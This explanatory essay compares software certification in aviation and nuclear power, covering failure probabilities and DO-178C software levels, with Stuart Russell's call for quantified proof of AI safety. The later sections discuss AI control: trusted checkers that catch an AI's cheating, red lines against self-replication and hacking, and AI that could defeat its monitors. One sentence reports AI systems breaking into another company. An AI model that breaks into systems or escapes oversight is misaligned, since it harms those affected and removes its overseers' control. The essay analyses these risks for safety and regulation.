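# Process-based software certification in aviation and nuclear power, and the demand for quantified proof of AI safety

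## What it means to certify safety software

Safety certification is the procedure by which a public authority decides whether a system whose failure could kill people may go into service. Aircraft and nuclear power plants both go through it, and both now depend on software. Programs move the control surfaces of modern airliners and, in some nuclear plants, trigger reactor shutdowns. The authorities include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the national nuclear regulators. They developed their methods for conventional software, but people now also refer to them when discussing the safety of artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers hold that these industries demand numerical proof of safety, and that nobody can supply such proof for deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples.

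Certification practice varies a good deal between industries and countries, but Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, finds the same structure in all of it. An applicant makes claims about safety, offers evidence, and connects the two with an argument, which somebody then examines. The argument has to cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones, including component failures and unusual behavior in the system's environment. It also has to concern a particular system in a particular use. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, never software by itself, because experience has shown that many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

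### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, all of which people ordinarily call bugs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years, and many errors never cause a failure.

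*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives an example of how a fault can lead to an error and then a failure. A program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs, and the counter's highest value is 65,535. The fault is the choice of a counter too small for the job, and it is present from the first day. When the counter passes its limit, it goes back to zero, and that wrong value in memory is the error. If the program then produces a wrong output, it has failed. A designer who foresees the problem can build in what engineers call fault tolerance, such as a check that rejects an implausible count before it causes a failure.

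A system also fails when it does exactly what its specification says but the specification is wrong. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, illustrates this with an accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993. Software on the Airbus A320 disabled reverse thrust unless both the left and right landing gear were compressed, which the designers took to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. An A320 landed in heavy wind and aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It overran the runway and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots died. The official investigators blamed the crew for not aborting the landing, although they also noted deficiencies in the software. The committee distinguishes a requirement, which concerns the physical world, from a specification, which concerns the signals that pass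 in and out of the program. The software met its specification but not the requirement that reverse thrust be unavailable only in the air.

### Why a fixed program can have a failure probability

Much of reliability engineering developed around things that wear out. Nobody can predict the day a corroding valve will stick, but records of many similar valves give a usable estimate of how often it happens. This is called random hardware failure. Software does not wear out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe it as "pure design", meaning that its unreliability always comes from human mistakes. A mistake in requirements, design or code is a systematic fault, which causes failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. A spare valve gives some protection against a stuck valve, but a second computer running the same program contains the same fault.

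It is tempting to conclude that probability has no business here, since the program either contains a fault or does not. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the word "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, and leaves open when the next failure will come. Two things remain uncertain. Nobody knows exactly which inputs the program will meet in future, and nobody knows which of the inputs it has not yet met would make it fail. (Anyone who knew that would correct the fault.)

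Let p(x) be the probability that the next situation the program has to handle is x, and let F be the set of situations in which it fails. The probability that it fails next time is the sum of p(x) over all x in F. The program completely determines F, so the only randomness is in which situation comes next. For example, a program that fails only on 29 February behaves predictably on any given date, but if it is run once on a day picked at random from a four-year cycle, it fails with probability 1 in 1,461.

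The distribution p is the operational profile, the mix of inputs that a system receives in real use. If the profile changes, the failure probability changes, even if the code does not. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore insists that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable on that rocket, but when engineers reused it on Ariane 5, assumptions about its environment no longer held, and the rocket was lost.

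Daniels and Tudor, who work in British software-safety firms, dispute this use of probability. They argue that a program's reliability is either one or zero, and that the usual statistical model, the Bernoulli process, does not fit. That model assumes that each run's outcome is independent of the last and that the chance of failure stays constant, as with tosses of one biased coin. They imagine a program with the leap-day fault that starts work on 1 March 2016. By 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without trouble and observers have every confidence in it, but it fails on 29 February.

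Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a textbook sampling mistake, because the trial left out a kind of date on which the program would have to work. They grant that the coin-tossing model does not suit every system, and point to more general models for the others. They argue that it does suit a reactor protection system, where one demand may come a year after the last and so is unlikely to be affected by it. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise objects that the examples do not meet the conditions for using the model. The replies seem right in principle, since a bad sample gives a wrong estimate of a probability but does not show that there was no probability to estimate. In practice, though, an assessor still has to know what a program's behaviour depends on before drawing a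 fair sample, and other dependencies can be harder to think of than the date.

### Failure rates and failures on demand

There are two measures of how often a system fails. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, and suits equipment that works continuously. In the National Research Council committee's example of a railway signal, a wrong "stop" might be tolerable once in 10,000 hours, because it only delays trains, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a system fails to act when it is needed, and suits equipment that acts only when called on, such as a reactor shutdown system. Littlewood cites a requirement of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour for aircraft flight control, and a pfd of 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) for the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British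 nuclear power station.

The aviation and nuclear figures differ by a factor of a million, but they are in different units, and converting one to the other requires knowing how often demands arise. In another of the committee's examples, a protection system fails at most once in a thousand demands, and the plant needs it at most ten times a year. That gives at most one expected failure a century, or roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour, which reduces the gap to about a thousand. If the plant turns out to need the system a hundred times a year, the same software could fail once a decade with the same pfd. In that case, the committee would have the operator withdraw the system, or protect it in some other way, until someone had re-examined the assumptions.

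Both figures are targets. A regulator can set a target for a whole system without asking anyone to measure the software against it, so the kind of evidence the regulator accepts matters at least as much as the number.

### Evidence and the forms of approval

Process evidence concerns how people specified, built, reviewed and verified the software, and includes records showing that the programmers followed a coding standard. Product evidence concerns the finished software, such as its operating history, a formal proof about its code, or the results of a test in which it had to shut down a simulated reactor.

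The National Research Council committee doubts that process evidence can support conclusions about software the way it does for factory goods. When a production line makes thousands of identical bolts, the manufacturer can test a sample to assess the line, and from that infer the quality of the remaining bolts. Software developers rarely make the same program twice, and even an organisation with the best process can produce a seriously flawed one. The committee still wants process evidence, because even perfect test results are of little use unless somebody can show, from version-control records, that the program on the aircraft is the one that passed the tests.

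Authorities organise the evidence in three main ways. Under a prescriptive standard, the authority names the methods, such as a particular programming language or kind of test, and the manufacturer shows that it used them. Under an objectives-based standard, the authority sets goals, such as tests that exercise every part of the code, and the manufacturer chooses how to meet them. In a safety case, the manufacturer writes the argument itself. For a radiotherapy machine, it might claim that the dose will never exceed a stated intensity, point to a mechanical interlock that limits the beam, and submit extensive tests of the interlock as evidence.

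These forms overlap. Rushby treats the guidance for aircraft software (DO-178B when he wrote, DO-178C now) as the model of an objectives-based standard. The National Research Council committee uses DO-178 as its example of process-based assurance, because DO-178 requires a particular kind of test for the most critical software.

They also disagree somewhat about which approach is better. The committee expects a case built on explicit goals to be usually far stronger than one that rests on a prescribed process, since a developer can follow a standard faithfully and never show directly that the product has the properties that matter. Rushby is more guarded. He thinks standards carry decades of shared experience and set a solid minimum, but their drafters leave unwritten the argument that links the required evidence to safety, so a gap in it can pass unnoticed when a new system is unusual. A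 safety case states the argument explicitly and fits it to the particular system, but a single applicant's argument may get less collective scrutiny than a standard does. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

### Three meanings of "proof"

People who argue about whether a technology has been "proved" safe use the word in at least three senses, and much of the dispute over AI depends on which one a writer means.

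In the strictest sense, a proof is a mathematical argument about a model of the program. An engineer describes the program and its specification in a formal language and shows, often with a computer checking each step, that the program satisfies the specification for every possible input. The proof doesn't produce a failure probability, and within the model none is needed. But it can't show that the model's assumptions about the world are true. An engineer can prove that a traffic-light controller never sends a green signal in two conflicting directions at once, but the intersection is safe only if drivers stop at red, and someone who knows the domain has to confirm that they will. Similarly, proving that the A320's software met its specification would not have prevented the Warsaw accident.

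In a statistical demonstration, by contrast, an assessor runs the software on a large random sample from its operational profile, counts the failures, ideally none, and infers with stated confidence that the failure probability is below some bound. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing of the Sizewell B software eventually demonstrated the required failure probability of 10⁻³ with high confidence, though Littlewood says this testing came after the system was licensed. Here, "quantified proof" means any justified numerical upper bound on how often a system fails dangerously. Testing is the most direct way to establish such a bound, but only when the bound is fairly modest.

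Finally, proof can mean roughly what it means to a lawyer, a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that satisfies the body entitled to decide. The case may include theorems and test statistics, but it doesn't have to. Acceptance by a regulator does not establish a failure rate. In their reply to Daniels and Tudor, Littlewood and Strigini call it a simple fact that aviation regulators accept compliance with DO-178C in place of evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. They write that it is "a bold claim" to say compliance actually achieves that rate, and that this claim would need evidence of its own.

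A writer who says that aviation demands proof of its software may therefore be right in the third sense and wrong in the second. The claim that deep learning cannot supply such proof needs the same care. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat assurance as a justified bound on failures, but they add that testing alone cannot justify the most demanding bounds. The rest of the confidence has to come from a thorough understanding of how the system works inside. In their view, machine learning does not allow that understanding at present, because training shapes a model's inner workings by experiment and leaves them opaque. On this account, the number is missing because the system is not understood well enough. It remains to establish what aviation and nuclear power require of software before they trust lives to it, and whether deep learning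 falls short of that requirement or of something else.

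## The claim that safety-critical industries demand quantified proof

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, has publicly compared AI with aircraft and reactors since at least 2023. That July, Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told a Senate subcommittee that governments already regulate many risky technologies with reasonable success, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches. He said that providers of these products must show that they meet specified safety criteria before anyone may sell or deploy them, and that if a provider can't, "so be it". *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, puts the same rule in terms of risk: in industries with mature risk management, developers must show that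 their activities keep risk below an acceptable level.

Russell told the senators that nobody knew how to write a complete criterion for AI that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence. AI developers also had no accepted design template with reasonably guaranteed safety properties, as builders of standard nuclear plants do. In the meantime, he proposed some basic requirements, which he described as necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a company would have to withdraw a system that copied itself or broke into other computers.

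A year later, Russell (2024) went further in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, telling a meeting of AI safety researchers that AI as a whole, not just the study of its safety, would have to become "much more like aviation, and nuclear power". He objected to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that researchers receive a finished system and add the safety afterwards. He wants systems that are safe by construction. Engineers would build them from parts they understand, combined in ways they understand, and could then analyse the whole as they analyse an airplane or a power plant. If they did this properly, he said, they would not have to do any testing. That goes beyond current practice in both industries, where manufacturers and reactor builders test a great deal.

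In the same talk, Russell told a satirical story in which the aviation industry abandons the Wright brothers' machine and breeds larger and larger birds to carry passengers. The FAA refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. It tells the breeders to come back when they can prove that the birds are safe with very high probability. The breeders lobby Congress and get rid of the rules. Russell said that AI companies complain they could not comply with any regulation that required a high-confidence statement about safety. He replied that they chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements, and that this is their problem, not the human race's.

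It isn't always clear what kind of proof he means. In the 2024 talk he called for formal mathematical guarantees, yet the regulator in his story wants a high probability of safety. He was more explicit in February 2025, saying that governments must require "either statistical evidence or mathematical proof" in a form that others can check (Fichou, 2025, *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*). He would probably accept any justified upper bound on the chance of disaster, whether from a theorem or from a large enough sample.

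### The figures for tolerable risk

A regulator can use an upper bound on risk only after deciding how low it must be. Early in 2026 Russell urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He bases his own suggested levels on nuclear power, but has given different numbers on different occasions.

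Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* quotes Russell, in a December 2025 interview, reasoning from an acceptable chance of meltdown of one in ten million per year to an acceptable chance of extinction of one in 100 million to one in a billion. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) paraphrases him as citing one in ten million a year again at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, as the limit for European plants. The New World's *Germansplaining*, an undated column about a conference in Munich, also paraphrases him, but gives one in a million for a meltdown. One in ten million is the better attested figure because Whitworth quotes Russell directly.

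| Account | Tolerable meltdown risk per year | Tolerable extinction risk | Estimates of the risk from AI | How far AI exceeds the limit, in Russell's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth, December 2025 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 10 to 25% (three chief executives) | 100,000 to a million times |
| Mint, February 2026 | 1 in 10 million | not given | 10 to 20% (companies), 60 to 70% (some engineers) | 10 to 50 million times |
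| The New World, undated | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | about 10% (some chief executives) | 10 million times |

Some of the multiples in the last column do not follow from the figures beside them. The Munich multiple does, since a 10 per cent risk is ten million times the limit for extinction given there. In the December interview, the same risk would be at least ten million times the limit for extinction, but Russell said a million at most. His answer matches a comparison between a risk of 1 to 10 per cent and the figure for a meltdown. In New Delhi, even a 70 per cent risk would be only seven million times the nuclear limit that Mint reports. Getting 10 to 50 million requires comparing a risk of 10 to 50 per cent with a limit of one in 100 million.

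The units also differ, because the meltdown figure is a risk per year, whereas these accounts give the executives' estimates without a time period. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a decade would be about 1 per cent a year, which would shrink the excess by a factor of ten. None of these corrections helps the companies much, because the smallest multiple in the table is still 100,000.

The limit on meltdowns is also a target that engineers analyse a plant against, whereas the estimates for AI are opinions. Whitworth cites 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google, and describes Amodei's number as the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity, which need not mean extinction. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the New Delhi panel with Russell, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom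 in the next five years". Russell's argument requires only that no developer can justify a figure below the limit, not that any of these people is right. People inside the industry give answers from 10 to 70 per cent, which makes it hard to believe that any of them has a justified bound.

Russell's limit for extinction is lenient when judged by expected deaths. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, a figure used here only for illustration, extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many. Its probability would have to be 800,000 times smaller, or roughly one in eight trillion a year, for the expected deaths to be equal. Russell asks for a probability only 10 to 100 times smaller than that of a meltdown. In Munich he seems to have had another rationale, since the column compares one in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid, which people already live with.

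### Proposals for guaranteed safety

If nobody can justify a bound for present systems, researchers could try to build systems that allow one. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposes this. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a powerful AI that nobody trusts could write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. A small, trusted checker would reject the proof if the AI had made a mistake or tried to cheat. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that researchers will learn to extract the algorithms that neural networks have learned and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about. They argue that building provably safe systems is the only path that guarantees control over AI more capable than people.

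Russell would build the check into hardware. He told the 2024 meeting that computers now run more or less any software they receive unless a virus detector blocks it. He wants them to run only software that comes with a proof of safety. This technique, called proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s and needs no central authority to issue certificates, because each machine checks the proofs itself. He also suggested what he calls formal oracles, in which the AI only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical derivation. Such a system could state only true consequences of the information its users had given it. Russell thinks it would be reasonably easy to prove safe and would still have enormous economic value.

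David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general scheme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A mathematical world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A mathematical safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

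In an AI-controlled insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, and how uncertain those responses are. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that the AI's doses keep the chance below that limit for every patient and meal the model covers.

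The certificate in this example contains a number, so it could count as quantified proof, but the number depends on the model. If the verifier allows at most an ε chance of harm when the model is right, and there is a δ chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, then the overall chance of harm is at most ε + δ. With ε at one in a billion and δ at one in a hundred, that bound is about one in a hundred, and further work on the verifier would barely improve it. A medical physiologist might be able to make δ small for an insulin pump. For an AI that talks to millions of people and acts on the internet, the model would have to cover how all those people and machines respond, and it is difficult to see how anyone could justify a δ near one in 100 million.

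Specifying what to prove is also difficult. Russell concedes that "safe" is too general a property to define, and that it depends on context and culture. He would start with red lines, behaviours that are obviously unacceptable and that a regulator can define fairly clearly, such as AI systems replicating themselves without permission, breaking into other computer systems or advising terrorists on making biological weapons. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will not do these things, with a detector that users can't remove and an off switch as backups. Some of these behaviours are probably much harder to specify than others. Engineers know how to describe formally the copying of a program to another machine, but whether a paragraph about microbiology helps a terrorist depends on what it means and on what the reader already knows.

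Russell's own research seeks a guarantee in a different way. In what he calls an assistance game, a machine must act in people's interests but is uncertain what those interests are. It therefore has a reason to defer to people and, in the extreme case, to let them switch it off. He thinks researchers can prove, under certain assumptions, that people will be happy with the result. By July 2024, researchers in his field had such a system working in the video game Minecraft, though he acknowledged that it was some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

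Russell has kept up the demand since then without claiming that the means to satisfy it are ready. In the December 2025 interview, he still thought the most promising way to stop unsafe systems was the chip that checks software before running it, though Whitworth adds that this will be a challenge. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow its pace, Russell said that slowing down was the wrong way to think about it. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that he asked instead for a barrier that a developer may cross only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties. As an example of lost control, he cited OpenAI's systems, which had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Two years earlier, he had included breaking into other computers among his red lines.

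### The argument in premises

By then the comparison with aircraft and reactors had become a commonplace. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) invited readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison in that form concerns how much risk people will tolerate. It does not settle what evidence they should demand when a manufacturer claims that the risk is low, which is the harder question and the one that Russell's argument addresses. In its strongest form, his argument runs roughly as follows:

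1. Aviation, nuclear power and similar industries require a numerical upper bound on the chance of catastrophic failure.
2. The developer has to justify that bound before the system goes into service.
3. Nobody can justify such a bound for a system that relies on deep learning.
4. AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic should meet the same requirement.
5. Therefore, nobody should deploy deep learning where its failure could be catastrophic.

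The claim that deep learning cannot meet the requirement rests partly on opacity. Russell told the Senate that people can look inside a trained network but largely cannot understand it. He also described experiments that suggest test results are a poor substitute for understanding. His research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, and found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. An estimate of the programs' chance of losing, based on games against ordinary opponents, would have been tiny. It would have been accurate for that operational profile but far too low once someone looked for a weakness.

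This supports the claim about systems that engineers train and then deploy as they are. The support is weaker if a neural network proposes a program and a trusted checker verifies it, since the bound would then apply to the program. Russell would presumably agree, as he favours such designs. The conclusion may therefore have to be that developers should not rely on a network's own behaviour for safety unless they can justify a bound on it, which is narrower than a ban on deep learning in dangerous applications.

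The claim that safety-critical industries demand quantified proof may be true of a whole aircraft or power plant but false of the software inside it. Russell's nuclear figures all concern meltdowns, which depend on a reactor's pumps, valves, operators and physical design as well as its software, so a limit for the plant need not come with a numerical limit for each program. Littlewood and Strigini noted in their 2022 reply to Daniels and Tudor that aviation regulators accept compliance with DO-178C in place of evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

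Much therefore depends on whether an AI model is more like the program or the plant. A network that reads instruments in a cockpit is a component, with pilots and other equipment around it. Russell is mainly concerned with systems that could defeat the people and equipment around them, and he said in Munich that nobody can easily constrain an entity more intelligent than themselves. If that is right, operators, monitors and off switches add little protection, and a limit for the model and its protections together is in effect a limit for the model alone. If it is wrong, a developer could try to meet the limit with those protections, much as is done in a plant.

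Russell could also give up the claim about software in these industries and still insist on quantified proof for AI. He would then have to defend the requirement by the scale of the possible harm, and could no longer say that he was holding AI developers only to the standard regulators already apply to software for airliners and reactors.

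## How aircraft software is certified

On many modern airliners, a computer reads the position of the pilot's stick and works out how far to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. Engineers call this fly-by-wire. A mistake in the program could destroy the aircraft, so the manufacturer has to meet the strictest requirements before an authority will approve the aircraft. One requirement limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, but the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the program itself meets this limit.

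In the United States, the basic rule for airliners is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness regulations. The worse the effects of a failure, the less likely it must be. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, revised criteria dating from 1970. The FAA wanted consistent standards because systems such as fly-by-wire have become much more integrated, and requirements written for separate systems could leave a hazard uncovered. The new rule also follows European wording more closely. An accompanying advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes acceptable ways to comply, though manufacturers may propose others.

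### From hazard to severity class

The manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as controlling pitch, and work out what would happen if each one went wrong. At this stage it does not matter whether software, cables or hydraulics will carry out the function. Pitch control might stop altogether, respond wrongly to the stick, or move the elevators without a command. Rushby notes that wrong or unintended behaviour is often more serious than loss of function.

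Each of these outcomes is a failure condition, an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures or errors. Engineers assign each condition to one of five classes, taking into account the phase of flight and the weather. The circular sets a permitted likelihood for each class, in words and as an average probability per flight hour.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
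|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

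Elevators driving the nose down at low altitude would be catastrophic, while an autopilot that stopped holding altitude in cruise might be a minor failure if the crew could easily take over. The classification depends partly on what pilots will do. A manufacturer that relies on them must verify that they will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The circular also implements an instruction from Congress, passed after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

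The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition. With narrow exceptions, the manufacturer has to assume that any one part will fail, however reliable it is. An elevator actuator that failed only once in ten billion hours would still need a backup if its failure could bring down the aircraft.

### Where the one-in-a-billion limit comes from

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. Rushby shows how to turn this into a number. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. The fleet will fly

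100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9.9 million hours, or about 10⁷.

Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which makes 100 conditions in all. If the whole fleet is to have no more than about one catastrophe from all of them together, each condition can have a probability of at most

1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Each condition would then have about a 1 per cent chance of occurring during the life of the fleet. The expected number of catastrophes from all 100 conditions would still be one, so "not expected to occur" applies to each condition separately but not to the whole set.

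The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from accident records. When British regulators prepared to certify Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems. They wanted the new aircraft to have fewer system-caused accidents than this, so they set a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking the combined probability of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of the target. The FAA adopted the 10⁻⁹ figure in 1982 and has kept it.

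Both calculations depend on the same round guess of 100 conditions, and the fleet in Rushby's version is small by modern standards. He points out that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands and that airlines fly them more intensively. A fleet of 5,000, with the same hours per aircraft, would fly about 500 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.5 times on average during that fleet's life, which is hard to describe as "not expected to occur". Aircraft have had a better safety record than the calculations assumed, and the figure is still used as a convention.

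The FAA describes its numerical probability limits as aids to engineering judgement for hazards that engineers can control statistically, not as goals for the accident rate. Because data on component failures are imprecise, a calculated probability up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. Even a calculated probability below the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

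### Hardware failures and development errors

For hardware, the calculation can be simple. Suppose pitch control has a working channel and a standby, and the standby can fail without anyone noticing. If the standby fails once in 100,000 hours on average and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it is at most about one in 1,000. If the working channel fails once in a million hours, the aircraft will lose both about once in a billion hours. The 2024 rule sets explicit limits on such hidden failures because the earlier regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure combined with one other failure could cause a catastrophe.

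Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and two computers running the same program may not fail independently. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It lists mistakes in requirements, design and implementation among the possible common causes.

The circular assigns no probability to those mistakes. It defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer works as intended, and adds that errors may cause failures but "are not considered to be failures". It uses "error" differently from Avižienis and colleagues' taxonomy, to cover mistakes by pilots and mechanics as well as development mistakes, which are systematic faults.

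In a simple system, engineers can find development errors by testing every case or inspecting the design directly. A fly-by-wire computer has far too many possible states for either method, so the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to establish, with adequate confidence, that errors have been found and corrected. The work must be more rigorous when the possible effects are more severe. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of errors by crews and mechanics. Certification therefore uses probability calculations for part failures and relies on checks, procedures and judgement to deal with mistakes by the people who program, maintain and fly the aircraft.

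This division causes problems when a calculation includes both software and hardware. Engineers often combine failure probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events would make the system fail. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a system in which a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part has no backup. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part a rate of 10⁻⁵. An analyst who has no figure for the program may enter an implausibly low one, such as 10⁻⁹. The program and its backup then appear to fail together with a probability of only 10⁻¹¹, so the third part looks like the only one worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the pair fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and is ten times as great a risk as the third part. An invented figure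 can therefore lead a manufacturer to put money, weight and electrical power into the wrong component.

### Software levels are not failure rates

Engineers assign each program a software level based on how badly it could affect the aircraft. Level A is for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, Level B for hazardous, Level C for major, Level D for minor and Level E for no safety effect. DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety authority, bases the level on the worst credible failure condition, so the program for pitch control is Level A even if most of its possible failures would be harmless. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) classifies passenger entertainment as Level E.

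A catastrophic failure condition, such as loss of pitch control, leads to a limit of 10⁻⁹ in the safety assessment and to Level A for the software. The limit applies to the failure condition, whose probability engineers calculate from hardware failures. Level A determines how much work the developer must do on the program. Many summaries nevertheless print a failure rate beside each level, probably because the same condition leads to both. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, includes such a column in its *DO-178C Guidance*, and *Beyond Tradition* (2023) lists a component's failure rate among the things that determine its level.

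DO-178C, the standard that defines the levels, warns against this reading. The passage, which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes, rules out putting a figure on the chance of a software error "in the same way as for random hardware failures". Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* also explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, so the industry relies on assurance processes. A table that gives Level A software a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is therefore wrong, whether readers take the figure as a measurement or as something the developer had to demonstrate.

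### What DO-178C requires

RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote DO-178C. RTCA published it in December 2011 to replace DO-178B, which dated from 1992. Compliance is voluntary in principle. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* allows an applicant to use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

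*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) describes the aim of software certification as ensuring that the software correctly implements the system requirements given to it. This is narrower than ensuring safe flight, because other engineers are responsible for getting those requirements right.

Before writing the software, the developer writes plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The developer also writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which explains how it intends to comply, so that the authority can object early. DO-178C does not prescribe one way to organise the work. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), for example, adapts Scrum, a method in which teams work in short repeated cycles.

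The developer then normally writes requirements at two levels. A high-level requirement for the pitch program might forbid it to command more than 10 degrees of elevator above 300 knots. The low-level requirements would be detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code, specifying which airspeed value to compare with the limit and what to send to the actuator. The software team also adds some requirements that don't derive from those it was given. If it decides how often the program must check a sensor, for example, it has to record the reason and report the decision to the engineers responsible for the whole system, because the choice may affect safety in ways that programmers cannot see.

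Traceability links each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers can follow these links to find requirements the developer forgot to implement, or code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* describes traceability and predictable use of computing resources as proxies for safety, reliability and predictability.

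Reviewers examine the requirements, the architecture and the source code. They check, for instance, whether the program will always finish its calculation in time and whether rounding errors could accumulate. Testers then derive every test from the requirements. Some tests use normal inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a sudden airspeed reading of zero in cruise. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, notes that developers cannot fully satisfy the robustness criteria unless the requirements specify the correct response to abnormal inputs. Writing these tests can therefore expose gaps in the requirements, such as a missing rule for how the program should handle a false zero.

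For some objectives, someone other than an item's developer must verify it. For example, the person who coded a low-level requirement may not write its test cases. Under configuration management, the developer tracks every version and change, and must be able to rebuild the finished program from the archived source code. At the end, the developer submits a summary that includes any known problems still in the software, their possible effects, and the reasons for leaving them. An authority can therefore approve a Level A program with known faults if it accepts the reasons.

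Rushby gives the number of DO-178B objectives at each level. The usual published totals for DO-178C are slightly different.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | DO-178B objectives | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |

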